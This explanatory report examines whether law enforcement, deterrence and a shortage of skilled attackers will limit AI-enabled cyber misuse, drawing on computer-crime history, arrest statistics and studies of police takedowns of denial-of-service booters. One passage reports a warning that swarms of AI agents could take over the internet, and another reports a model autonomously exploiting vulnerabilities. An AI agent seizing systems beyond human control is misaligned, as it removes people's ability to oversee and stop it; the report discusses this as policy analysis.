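# Do legal penalties and a shortage of attackers limit AI misuse? The evidence from computer crime

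## What is the argument that law and a shortage of attackers limit AI misuse?

AI misuse is the use of an AI system by a person who intends harm or crime. Harm that an AI system causes without such a person is a separate problem. Computer crime provides the longest record relevant to misuse. For decades anyone with a laptop and an internet connection could attempt a basic attack, yet serious attacks have been rarer and less destructive than many officials and security experts predicted. One explanation is that the law deters people, few are both able and willing to attack, and defenders can use the same tools as attackers. If this is right, the same factors may limit AI misuse. Critics reply that attackers were few because attacks took skill and labour, and that AI removes the need for both.

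Many attacks on computers begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is the code or method that makes use of the flaw. Attackers can also target people through phishing, which means sending messages that trick the recipient into giving up a password or bank details. An intruder may steal money or files, or install ransomware, which locks the victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. In penetration testing, companies hire specialists to try these attacks on them before criminals do. The specialists often run the same programs as criminals. Tools and knowledge that serve both attack and defence are called dual-use. A recent addition to these tools is the AI agent, an AI system that uses other software to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction.

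### A catastrophe that did not come

Warnings of disastrous cyber-attacks were common by 2010. In July of that year, The Economist's *War in the fifth domain* described a scenario from Richard Clarke, a former White House official for counter-terrorism and cyber-security, in which the United States breaks down within 15 minutes as refineries explode, trains derail, air-traffic control collapses and the eastern power grid fails. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, called such an attack "movie-script stuff" in the same article. In his 2012 speech *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers could derail trains full of lethal chemicals, contaminate city water or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country.

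The cyberattacks that followed were expensive but only occasionally deadly. Within six weeks in 2017, North Korea's WannaCry and Russia's NotPetya spread around the world and disrupted critical services. In *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* (2025), Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor and former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, puts their combined damage at more than $10 billion. He also notes that official statistics in most developed countries tend to record no deaths from cyberattacks. Hospitals are the most likely exception. A 2023 University of Minnesota study estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The exact toll is hard to establish because the victims were already critically ill.

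John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI sees this history as a reason for calm. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, he points out that NotPetya, potentially the costliest attack ever, did $10 billion of damage, and that very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions. Carissa Véliz of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI objects in the same article that nobody has a comparable record for language models and the ways people now use them, so the old numbers may make people feel safer than they are.

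The older figures are also out of date. In October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Matthews (2026), in *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*, reports that the analysis firm TRM Labs attributes the theft with high confidence to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit. Wilson (2026), in *The AI cyber threat is already here*, lists attacks in the same year on supermarket freezers in Europe and on the control systems of American water utilities. These are serious events, and the attacks on water utilities come close to one of Panetta's examples, but the mass-casualty attack that Clarke and Panetta described has still not happened.

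### The Digital Security Equilibrium

*The Digital Security Equilibrium*, an essay Martin published in June 2025 on the website of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, sets out the fullest version of the argument. It gives three reasons why cyberspace has seen constant harm without catastrophe.

One is that people rarely leave human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled and diverted many flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely because crews had backup communications and could fly manually. Trains should stop when signals fail. A hacker can therefore stop transport without killing many people, and Martin thinks the same is true of most sectors apart from healthcare.

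Another reason is that only a few highly capable actors have the most devastating tools. Young criminals working alone have stolen data and cash and damaged networks. But the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme and Russia's sabotage of the French broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015 took years of preparation, skilled people, covert infrastructure and some luck. The states capable of such attacks also consider the consequences. American officials judge that China could launch devastating attacks on US infrastructure but is unlikely to do so outside a serious escalation, most likely over Taiwan.

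The remaining reason is dual use, meaning that defenders can use the same techniques as attackers. Both scan the internet for machines that lack the latest security fixes. When security firms detect malicious code or a new vulnerability, they commonly publish the remedy for everyone to apply. Defenders often lose, but Martin judges that attackers have never held a comprehensive advantage.

Martin's verdict on AI differs across the three. Societies can go on choosing to keep humans and backups in charge of safety. Defenders should be able to keep pace if governments and the security industry invest. Martin calls the scarcity of capable attackers the "most worrying and fraying" of the three. In Martin's view, AI creates no "magical new weapons", but it improves some malicious capabilities and makes attacks cheaper and easier. Newcomers may also lack the caution of China or Russia; Martin has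 in mind terrorist groups that have long wanted powerful cyber capabilities but never obtained them. A commercial market adds to the problem. Pegasus, a spying tool from the Israeli company NSO Group, had capabilities that normally only leading states possess, and it ended up with a wide range of buyers.

This list does not include legal punishment. Martin describes governments holding back because of how other governments might respond, so his account is weak evidence about whether ransomware gangs fear prison. He did mention law enforcement in a later exchange. In 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Martin called this "not a credible warning", in part because Amodei had not explained how such a network would escape the police, as Johnson (2026) reported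 in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. But that dispute was about agents acting without a criminal in charge, so it does not show that the law restrains human criminals.

### Three premises, and the reply to them

The case for restraint rests on three premises, and any of them could be false while the others stay true.

The first premise is that punishment deters, meaning that people refrain from crime because they fear being punished. Deterrence depends on how certain, severe and swift the punishment is. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that before AI the threat of criminal sanctions probably kept attacks below the level that money alone would predict. They write that investigators trace many attackers through human habits, such as the way someone designs an exploit or reuses old malicious code, and that extradition treaties let American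 prosecutors reach people abroad. They add that governments, including those of China and Russia, pressure hackers at home whose attacks might cause diplomatic trouble. The argument is plausible, but the evidence they cite is mainly individual cases, such as the arrest of an alleged Chinese hacker who was travelling in Italy. These cases show that the law can reach some people, but not how many others it has deterred.

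Law can also prevent crime through incapacitation, which means removing the offender or the offender's equipment. This would work even if every criminal ignored the risk of arrest.

The second premise is that few people are both able and willing to attack, but a person can easily be one without the other. Murphy and Stone observe that well-paid software jobs reward many of the same skills as hacking, so many people who could attack have better options. Other people are willing but unable. In 2010 The Economist offered two guesses about why al-Qaeda had used the internet mostly for propaganda: jihadists might lack the ability to blow up a refinery by hacking it, or they might prefer the spectacle of suicide bombing. Help from an AI system can enable the first kind of jihadist to carry out such an attack, but it does nothing to change the second kind's preference. The effect of AI on the number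 of attackers therefore depends on how many people are willing but unable today, and nobody can count them directly because they have not attacked anything.

The third premise is that dual-use tools help defenders at least as much as attackers. It can be false even if the tools are equally suited to attack and defense, because defenders benefit only if they use them. A program that finds vulnerabilities protects a company only if somebody there runs it and fixes what it finds.

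The opposing view is that most of this restraint came from the scarcity of human skill and time, which AI is ending. Komaitis (2026) argues in *Cybersecurity will swallow digital policy in the AI age* that expertise was rare, exploits took time to develop and operations needed coordination, and that AI is rapidly removing these constraints. There is good evidence that AI can supply the skill. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes how Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser on its own. Murphy and Stone add that AI also undermines deterrence. An agent that writes new exploits and works around the clock shows fewer of the habits that investigators use to identify a person, so more people may risk an attack. If they are right, AI weakens both the premise about punishment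 and the premise about scarce attackers.

Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* lists several mechanisms that limit how much attacks increase when attackers' tools improve. An attack has many steps, so if AI automates the writing of phishing emails, laundering the money may become the bottleneck. Attackers also run out of easy targets. Each additional attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the method and block it, and a surge of successful attacks leads victims and software makers to spend more on security. Some attackers hold back because they fear prosecution or retaliation, and cheaper tools change little for them. The Institute's example is a ransomware gang that apologised after one of its affiliates hit a children's hospital. These mechanisms weaken when AI automates all the slow steps at once, or when people who do not care about the consequences can use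 it.

### The attacker's calculation

How much the law matters next to skill and labour is partly a question of arithmetic. A person who attacks for money will go ahead if

gain > cost + (chance of punishment × penalty)

Gain means expected gain, so an attack that yields $50,000 one time in ten counts as $5,000. Before AI, the cost was largely the attacker's labour, valued at what they could have earned from honest work in the same hours. A good job market for programmers therefore reduces crime even without police, and more skilled people turn to hacking in countries with little technology industry.

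In a hypothetical attack before AI, the expected gain is $5,000 and the labour costs $4,000. The attacker has a 0.3% chance of being punished and would regard the punishment as equivalent to losing $200,000, so the expected penalty is 0.003 × $200,000 = $600. The expected profit is $5,000 − $4,000 − $600 = $400, so a person who cares only about money would carry out the attack. If the chance of punishment were 0.5%, the expected penalty would be $1,000 and the attack would no longer be worth making.

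Labour is the larger restraint in this example, at $4,000 against an expected penalty of $600. The law can still decide the outcome, because labour uses up most of the gain and a small expected penalty is then enough to make the attack unprofitable. To stop the attack through the law, the chance of punishment or the size of the penalty would have to rise by two thirds. A 10% rise in the cost of labour, to $4,400, would have the same effect, while a 10% fall would add $400 to the attacker's expected profit.

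Researchers who model attacks often leave out the law. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) defines the attacker's expected payoff as the chance of success times the value of the target, minus the cost of the attack, with no term for punishment. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025) sets the chance of catching the attacker at zero for most of its analysis, on the grounds that catching and penalising attackers is often impossible in the real world. When the model includes a substantial chance of a penalty, it can move from a state where attack and defence coexist to one where attackers give up. Penalties could therefore deter attackers in theory, but only data on arrests and criminals' behaviour can show whether real penalties are likely enough to do so.

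Even without the threat of prison, cost can explain much of why so few possible attacks happen. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft research report, asks why most internet users go unharmed each year even though so many have weak security. It argues that an attack on a mass of people has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

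The inequality leaves out several factors. Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of the chance of punishment, which may be far from the true chance. Some people attack for excitement or for a cause, and their gain has no obvious dollar value. A hacker employed by the North Korean state has little reason to expect punishment at home and may face worse for refusing. The inequality also omits incapacitation, because it works on people who have already decided that crime is worthwhile.

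### Attackers, attacks and harm

A prediction that AI will bring "more cyberattacks" can mean several things, because total harm is the number of attackers times the number of attacks each makes times the average harm per attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use nearly the same division, but split harm per attack into the chance of success and the damage a success does. They modelled nine kinds of attack and estimated how AI changes each factor. In seven of the nine, they estimated that AI systems of the time raised total risk above a baseline without AI, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The inputs were judgements made by human experts for one scenario and by language models playing experts for the rest, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

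A lack of skill limits the number of attackers. The cost of labour also keeps some people out, and it limits how many attacks each attacker can make. Fear of punishment could reduce both numbers, and it could also reduce the harm each attack does if it persuades criminals to stay away from hospitals.

Wilson reports that the security company Orange Cyberdefense tracked roughly 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, while the number of active extortion groups rose from 33 to 114. The number of groups grew about three and a half times, and cases per group rose by a little over a third, from about 45 to 62, so new groups explain most of the rise in cases. This is a rough guide because groups vary in size. Charl van der Walt, who leads the company's security research, attributes the growth to factors including wider use of digital systems, the professionalisation of cybercrime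 and cryptocurrencies that make it easier to collect payment. Any shortage of extortionists had begun to ease for reasons other than AI.

An attack can do great harm even when the attackers are few and gain little. WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, by Murphy and Stone's account, but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom payments. The victims lost about 16,000 times what the attackers received. A calculation that weighs only the attacker's gain and risk doesn't account for damage on that scale, which a single group was able to cause. The damage was limited because Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack began, and computers with the fix installed were immune.

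## How often are computer criminals caught and punished?

Punishment can deter only if the law forbids the act and the police have a realistic chance of catching whoever did it. There was often no law against what early hackers did. Most countries now have one, but arrests are still rare compared with the number of crimes.

### The law arrived after the crimes

The US Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. It banned unauthorised access to computers belonging to the federal government and banks, and to other computers when the crime crossed state lines. Its first well-known conviction was of Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell who released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help, in November 1988. The worm copied itself onto the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt, and it reached perhaps 6,000 computers,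 around a tenth of the internet at the time. A jury convicted him in January 1990. He could have gone to prison for five years, but the judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that he had not meant to cause damage, but the appeal court ruled in 1991 that intending the unauthorised access was enough.

Britain had no law against hacking when Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold broke into Prestel, an early online service, and into Prince Philip's mailbox on it. A jury convicted them of forgery in 1986, but higher courts overturned the verdict because typing in someone else's password was not forgery. Parliament then passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which made unauthorised access a crime. Prosecutors seldom used it at first. A minister's answer to the UK Parliament, *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, lists between four and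 eight prosecutions a year from 1991 to 1994, excluding the least serious offence, which officials could not count separately.

A gap in one country's law could protect an attacker from prosecution in other countries too. In May 2000, an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" carried a worm that overwrote files and mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book. It hit millions of computers. Investigators soon traced it to Onel de Guzman, a former computing student in Manila, but the Philippines had no law against writing or spreading such a program. Prosecutors tried to use a law on credit cards and passwords, then dropped the case in August. The country had passed a computer crime law in June, too late to cover the May attack. Extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries, so other countries could not have him extradited either. Two decades later, de Guzman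 admitted writing the worm.

The Budapest Convention, which countries began signing in November 2001, deals with this problem. Members must outlaw a common list of computer crimes, give their police the power to preserve electronic evidence, and help with each other's investigations. The convention had 82 members in June 2026, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The Philippines joined in 2018, but Russia and China have not joined.

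Russia instead pushed for a United Nations treaty, and the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists Russia, China, Iran and North Korea among the countries that signed it in October 2025. The United States has not signed. The treaty is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries had signed by 4 December 2026, but the treaty had only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. These are from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and Vietnam will extradite under the treaty only to members that also accept it as a basis for extradition.

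China has proposed extending the treaty to criminalise the deliberate spreading of false information with AI, and a broader Russian draft would cover the criminal use of AI (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). Anjum and Abdalla point out that the existing text can already apply to crimes committed with AI, because using AI does not in itself make an act a new kind of crime.

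### Three arrests per thousand reports

The enforcement gap is the difference between the number of computer crimes and the number that lead to an arrest. The best-known estimate of this gap came in 2018 from the American think tank Third Way. In *To Catch a Hacker*, Eoyang, Peters and colleagues calculated that about 3 in 1,000 incidents reported to the FBI lead to an arrest.

Eoyang and colleagues started from the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2016. No agency published a total for arrests, so they added up several sources. State and local police reported 581 arrests for hacking, and the Secret Service reported 251 for cybercrime. The FBI had made 105 such arrests in 2014 and 49 in 2015 but gave no figure for 2016, so they assumed the number had stayed in that range. The sum is 881 to 937 arrests, or about 0.3% of complaints. (They print 871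 to 927, which also rounds to 0.3%.) Only about one victim in six reports the crime, so they suggest the rate for all incidents is closer to 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

Eoyang and colleagues concede that the data are imperfect, and some of the flaws make the arrest rate look lower than it is. The complaints cover every sort of online crime, while most of the arrests are for hacking alone. By Third Way's count, at most 193,700 of the complaints described a breach or an attempted one. The local arrest figures are also incomplete, because the agencies reporting to the new national system served less than a third of the population (Mehta, 2019, *The Need for Better Metrics on Cybercrime*). Tripling the local arrests to allow for this and counting only the breach complaints would raise the rate to about 1%. Including arrests by foreign police would raise it further.

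Other flaws make the estimate overstate how often criminals are caught and punished. The FBI's complaint centre estimates that it hears of only 10–12% of incidents, according to Mehta, and a 2018 Gallup poll implies a figure nearer 1 in 90. Many arrests also end without a conviction. The FBI attributed only nine convictions in 2016 to its complaint data. The 0.3% estimate could therefore be several times too high or too low, but no plausible correction makes arrest likely for a single crime.

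Third Way contrasts its figure with the share of crimes that American police cleared in 2016, which was 18% for property crime and 46% for violent crime. The comparison exaggerates a real gap. Police clear a case when they charge someone with it, so charging one burglar with 30 burglaries clears 30 cases, while arresting one hacker for attacks on 30 victims adds only one to Third Way's count.

Reports have since grown much faster than any documented growth in arrests. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* reports that the FBI received more than a million complaints in 2025, so American police would have needed over 3,000 arrests that year to keep arrests at 0.3% of complaints. It is hard to check whether they made that many, because the FBI stopped publishing its own figures after 2015. Federal courts sentenced 2,590 people for crimes involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web from 2014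 to 2021, about 320 a year.

### British prosecutions and African mass arrests

British figures come from different records but give a similar rate, about 3 prosecutions for every 1,000 recorded hacking cases. In 2019, police recorded 17,600 hacking cases and there were 57 prosecutions under the Computer Misuse Act, according to ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019*. RPC's *Hacking prosecutions fall for a further year* (2018), a law firm's analysis, counts 47 prosecutions under the Act in 2017, down from 57 in 2016.

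In the latest official count, 197 offences under the Act reached a first court hearing in the year to March 2025, according to an answer from the Solicitor General published in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025). This is a count of offences, and one defendant can be charged with several, so it does not show that prosecutions have quadrupled since 2017. The annual count has ranged from 179 to 232 since 2020. *Computer misuse incidents fall 21% in latest crime survey data* reports that the national crime survey estimated 686,000 incidents of computer misuse in England and Wales in the year to September 2025. Compared with the 197 offences that reached court, that is about one charge for every 3,500 incidents.

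Not all of these defendants are hackers in the usual sense. The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019) mentions a bank clerk who passed customers' details to her boyfriend. Hackers who steal money may face fraud charges, which the count leaves out. Those convicted under the Act usually avoided prison. In 2018, nine of the 45 people convicted went into custody, and the most common fines were between £300 and £500.

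International operations make far more arrests. In October 2026 the police organisation INTERPOL announced the results of Operation Serengeti III, in which 21 countries, nearly all African, arrested 1,462 suspects in about two months. Investigators identified 65,929 victims and losses of more than $385 million, according to INTERPOL's *Cybercrime crackdown in Africa nets 1,462 arrests, recovers over USD 105 million* (2026). Comparable operations have grown from 14 arrests in 2023, according to INTERPOL's *Cybercrime* (2023), to 1,006 in the first Serengeti operation in 2024 and 1,209 in the second in 2025.

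Serengeti III identified about 45 victims per arrest, while Third Way's figures imply more than 300 complaints per arrest. The difference doesn't show that African police are more effective, because INTERPOL counted only victims whom investigators had connected to the networks under investigation, and nobody knows how many others there were. The Hacker News' *INTERPOL Arrests 1,462 Suspects, Disrupts 10,909 Cybercrime Networks in Global Crackdown* (2026) mostly describes frauds that required little or no hacking. Of those arrested, 365 (a quarter) were foreign nationals in Uganda whom police linked to investment and pension scams. The operation shows that police can arrest organised fraudsters in large numbers when governments cooperate, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can catch skilled intruders.

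### Why so few crimes lead to an arrest

Most computer crimes are never investigated because the police do not hear of them. Turner, writing for Britain's statistics office (ONS), reports from the national crime survey that only about 1 in 14 computer misuse offences in England and Wales reaches the police or the national fraud reporting service. Victims may not report a crime because they do not expect to get their money back, and companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Many losses are also too small to justify an investigation. Among fraud victims who lost money in the year to March 2025, 70% lost less than £250, according to the ONS.

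When a victim does report an attack, investigators have to connect it to a person, which is called attribution. An attacker can take payment in cryptocurrency and route traffic through other people's computers in several countries, so the trail may lead only to another victim. Victims often have no usable records of the intrusion, and in many countries internet companies have no duty to keep theirs.

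Few police officers can investigate computer crime. *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Forbes Solicitors, which found that fraud and computer misuse offences rose by 88% in five years while specialist staff grew by 31%. There are now an average of 448 offences per specialist, up from about 311 in 2020. In the United States, Eoyang and colleagues found that private companies were hiring away senior FBI cyber officials with salaries that could exceed $300,000.

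Investigations take longer when the evidence is in another country. Police usually have to ask their own government to send a formal request to the foreign government, which may need a court order to get records from a company. The company may have deleted them by then. A protocol to the Budapest Convention would speed this up by letting investigators request some subscriber details directly from companies abroad. By June 2026, 52 countries had signed it but only four had ratified it, and it needs five to take effect.

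Even a complete case may not lead to an arrest if the suspect lives in a safe haven, a country that will not hand over or prosecute its hackers. The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia or China. American prosecutors indicted Dmitry Khoroshev in 2024 as the alleged administrator of LockBit, a ransomware group that took more than $500 million from its victims, but TechTarget reports that he is believed to still be in Russia. Ken Bagnall, who runs the security company Silent Push, told TechTarget that attackers choose their targets and place their servers with such obstacles in mind. If Bagnall is right, the arrest rate is low partly because criminals plan around these obstacles, and extra investigators would achieve little when a suspect is in a country that will not hand him over.

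### Risk per offence and risk per offender

Third Way concluded from its estimate that cybercriminals operate with "near impunity". That does not follow from a low rate per incident, because many offenders commit more than one crime. If each offence carries a chance *p* of arrest, and the offences are independent of each other, the chance of at least one arrest over *n* offences is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

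With *p* at 0.3% and 100 offences, this is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%. The result depends heavily on whether *p* is Third Way's rate for reported incidents or its lower rate for all incidents.

| Number of offences | Chance of arrest at 0.3% per offence | Chance of arrest at 0.05% per offence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 26% | 5% |
| 500 | 78% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 39% |

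Nobody knows how many offenders there are, so the same number of arrests could mean that each offender faces almost no risk of arrest or a high one. If 100,000 people were behind the complaints of 2016, the roughly 900 arrests caught fewer than 1% of them. If 3,000 people were responsible, with about 100 complaints each, the arrests caught 30%, or 26% by the formula, which allows for the same person being arrested twice.

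The assumption that each offence carries an independent risk is also doubtful. Repeated offences can be riskier than the formula implies, because a criminal who reuses a nickname, a piece of code or a cryptocurrency account lets investigators connect cases that they could not have solved separately. Linked thefts are also more likely to get a detective's attention, since a single £200 theft rarely does, but 500 of them amount to £100,000.

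In other cases the formula overstates the risk. A hundred people who fall for the same mass email produce a hundred complaints, but the sender has left roughly one set of clues. And whatever protects an offender the first time, such as skill or a friendly government, usually still protects them the hundredth time. Suppose that nine in ten offences are committed by people the police cannot reach, and that each of the rest carries a 3% chance of arrest. The average chance of arrest per offence is still 0.3%, but only the people within reach face any risk, and after 100 offences each of them has a 95% chance of having been arrested.

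The SamSam ransomware attacks, which crippled Atlanta's city government in 2018, show both effects. The attackers had collected about $6 million since 2015, and a report by Eoyang and colleagues said it was safe to assume they never expected to be caught. Within weeks of the report, American prosecutors had identified and indicted two men for the attacks. Both were in Iran, and neither was arrested.

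Criminals who are out of reach of the police can still be caught later. Deniss Zolotarjovs, a Latvian who negotiated payments for ransomware gangs, had been living in Moscow. Police arrested him in Georgia, which extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to eight and a half years in prison in May 2026.

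## Do arrests, sentences and warnings reduce computer crime?

The law may still deter people when few offenders are arrested, because people can fear a small risk. Criminologists have spent decades studying how offenders respond to punishment, mostly for ordinary crime. Daniel Nagin of Carnegie Mellon University, who has reviewed this research several times, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of the sentence. Adding police in high-crime areas tends to reduce crime, while lengthening already long sentences does little to reduce it.

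Offenders often don't know what sentence they risk, and a tenth year in prison means little to someone who expects to get away with it. Doubling the penalty therefore deters them less than doubling the chance of punishment, though the two would deter equally if offenders simply multiplied the penalty by the chance of receiving it. If computer criminals are similar, tougher sentences will achieve little while arrests are rare.

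The market for booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, is the best place to test whether arrests, sentences and warnings reduce computer crime. Researchers can count these attacks without waiting for victims to report them, which is rarely possible with computer crime. The attacks flood a target with traffic until it stops working. For $10 to $20 a month, a customer with no technical skill can order short attacks that take a home internet connection or a poorly protected website offline. The crimes are mostly petty. Most customers want to throw an opponent out of an online game, and some are teenagers trying to stop a school exam.

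### How researchers count the attacks

Many booters bounce their traffic off badly configured servers. The booter sends a server a small request with the victim's address forged as the sender's, and the server sends a much larger reply to the victim. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre runs about 100 decoys that imitate such servers. When a booter tries to use one, the decoy records the victim's address but does not flood the victim. The records show the number of attacks and the victim's country, but not the attacker's. The two countries are often the same, because online games usually match players within a country.

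In 2019 Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, compared five years of these records with the dates of police operations and court cases. They also used the running totals of attacks that booters publish to attract customers. Their statistical model, a negative binomial regression, covers the weeks from June 2016 to April 2019. In simplified form it is

log(expected attacks) = constant + trend + month + events

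The trend and month terms give the number of attacks to expect in a normal week. Collier and colleagues found five periods when the actual number fell well below this, added an event term for each, and then checked what had happened at the time. For the FBI operation of December 2018, the event term is −0.393, which means attacks were 32% lower than the model would otherwise predict (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68).

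| What happened at the time | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closed its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentenced a teenager who had worked with the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seized the booter Webstresser and arrested its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| An American court sentenced one of the makers of Mirai, a program used in large attacks, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
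| The FBI seized 15 booter web addresses and arrested three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

This design can make a coincidence look like an effect. Police and courts acted about a dozen times in under three years, so an unrelated dip could easily fall close to one of these dates. Each of the three Christmases in the data also falls inside one of the dips, so the model had no ordinary Christmas for comparison. Collier and colleagues are cautious about cause and effect for reasons like these.

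After the Webstresser operation, attacks fell by 24% in the United States and 29% in Germany but rose by 146% in the Netherlands. Dutch police had led the operation, and Collier and colleagues believe that booter users were taking revenge. These differences between countries make coincidence less likely, because a general lull in the market would not have produced them.

### Court cases and arrests did little

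Two of the five dips followed sentences, but several other sentences in the same period were not followed by a dip, and Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect of publicised court cases. The 40% fall after the Mirai sentence is the largest in the table, but other events were disrupting the market in those weeks. The fall was also steeper in Poland (47%) than in the United States (31%), where the case took place.

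Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) point out in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* that longer sentences were not followed by larger falls in attacks. In April 2017 a British court sentenced the 19-year-old operator of the booter Titaniumstresser to two years in custody, and attacks did not measurably drop. The defendant in the vDOS case received a suspended sentence and stayed out of prison, yet attacks fell 24% just afterwards. These cases are too few to measure the effect of severity, but they fit Nagin's conclusion that it matters little.

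Arrests did no better at reducing attacks. The 2021 study counted 45 arrests in five campaigns. Attacks did not change significantly after three of the campaigns, which accounted for 38 of the arrests. The other seven arrests came with the seizure of Webstresser and the FBI's website seizures of December 2018. Attacks dipped after both, but the loss of the websites may explain the dips.

To find out why, Collier and colleagues interviewed nine people who ran booters and searched about 1.8 million messages from booter chat channels. Operators outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe because they thought arrests across borders were unlikely. Customers and small operators assumed the police would not bother with them. The researchers found no discussion of sentences in the channels. Operators who had heard of a case tended to assume that the person caught had made a mistake they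 themselves would avoid. Even people who read about an arrest can therefore see their own risk as unchanged.

### Closing websites worked for a few weeks

Seizing a website is a form of incapacitation, because the booter stops working. When police seized Webstresser, then the largest booter, they also cut off smaller ones that resold its attacks. But customers soon found other suppliers, so the seizure mostly displaced crime instead of ending it. Within a few weeks the market looked much as it had before.

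The FBI operation of December 2018 closed several booters at once, including two of the three largest, which made it harder for customers to move to another. Small booters could not cope with the sudden influx of customers, and some stopped working. The remaining large booter ended up with about 60% of the market. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name.

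The operation also deterred some of the people who kept the servers running. Several quit, and one told Collier and colleagues that such tedious work was no longer worth the risk. Few people in the market had the skills to replace them, so each departure could damage several booters. Those who quit were a small group who did not much enjoy the job, and they left because of a seizure that affected them directly rather than news of someone else's prison sentence.

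The closure of the HackForums section worked differently again, by making booters harder to find. The section was the main place where booters advertised and customers compared them. The forum's owner removed it after a phone call from an FBI agent, so the police needed to frighten only one person, who had a popular website to lose. Israeli police had arrested the two alleged operators of vDOS seven weeks earlier, however, and some of the fall may be due to that.

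Discussion on the forum may also have reduced attacks. Yue, Wang and Hui found in *See No Evil, Hear No Evil?* that when discussion of denial-of-service attacks on HackForums rose by 1%, the number of victims fell by between 0.03% and 0.12%. This is consistent with the finding about the closure, because discussing attacks and selling them can have opposite effects. It suggests that police gain more from removing the adverts than from stopping the discussion.

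### The larger seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating, and American and British police arrested seven people. The FBI chose its targets using data from the Cambridge researchers. *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a post on the researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that the FBI seized addresses belonging to 17 of the 20 busiest booters. Twelve days later, the number of attacks that booters reported had fallen by about half. The post estimates that recovery after the 2018 operation took about six weeks, rather than the ten weeks given in the 2019 paper, and predicts a longer disruption this time.

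The disruption lasted six weeks at most. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) followed the market through this operation and a second one in May 2023. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most used nearly the same name with a different ending, such as .net in place of .com. Few old customers followed, and the new addresses received 80–90% less traffic than the old ones. The number of attacks still recovered, mostly through small new booters. The two largest surviving booters did not absorb the lost business.

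Vu and colleagues estimate the temporary fall in attacks at 20–40%. They compared four sources: two networks of decoy servers, alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and the booters' own totals. All four show a significant fall in the type of attack booters commonly sell. In the statistical models, the fall ranges from about 13% in the booters' totals to 43% at one network of decoys.

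Even these figures may overstate the effect of the police action, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Attacks recorded by the Cambridge decoys fell by 39% after the December 2022 seizures, but they had also fallen by 37% at Christmas 2021, when there was no such operation. NETSCOUT's data show a similar fall in both years. The other two sources show no significant fall in 2021, so the seizures probably had some effect. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate of it as an upper limit.

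The second operation took 13 addresses from 11 booters, nine of which the FBI had already seized in December. All 11 came back, half of them within 42 hours, and attacks did not fall significantly. The first operation had probably removed the operators who were easiest to discourage. Of the 23 who never returned, two openly gave up and tried to sell their source code or find freelance work. Those who remained had already recovered from one seizure and knew how to respond to another. Repeating an operation may therefore have a much smaller effect than the first attempt.

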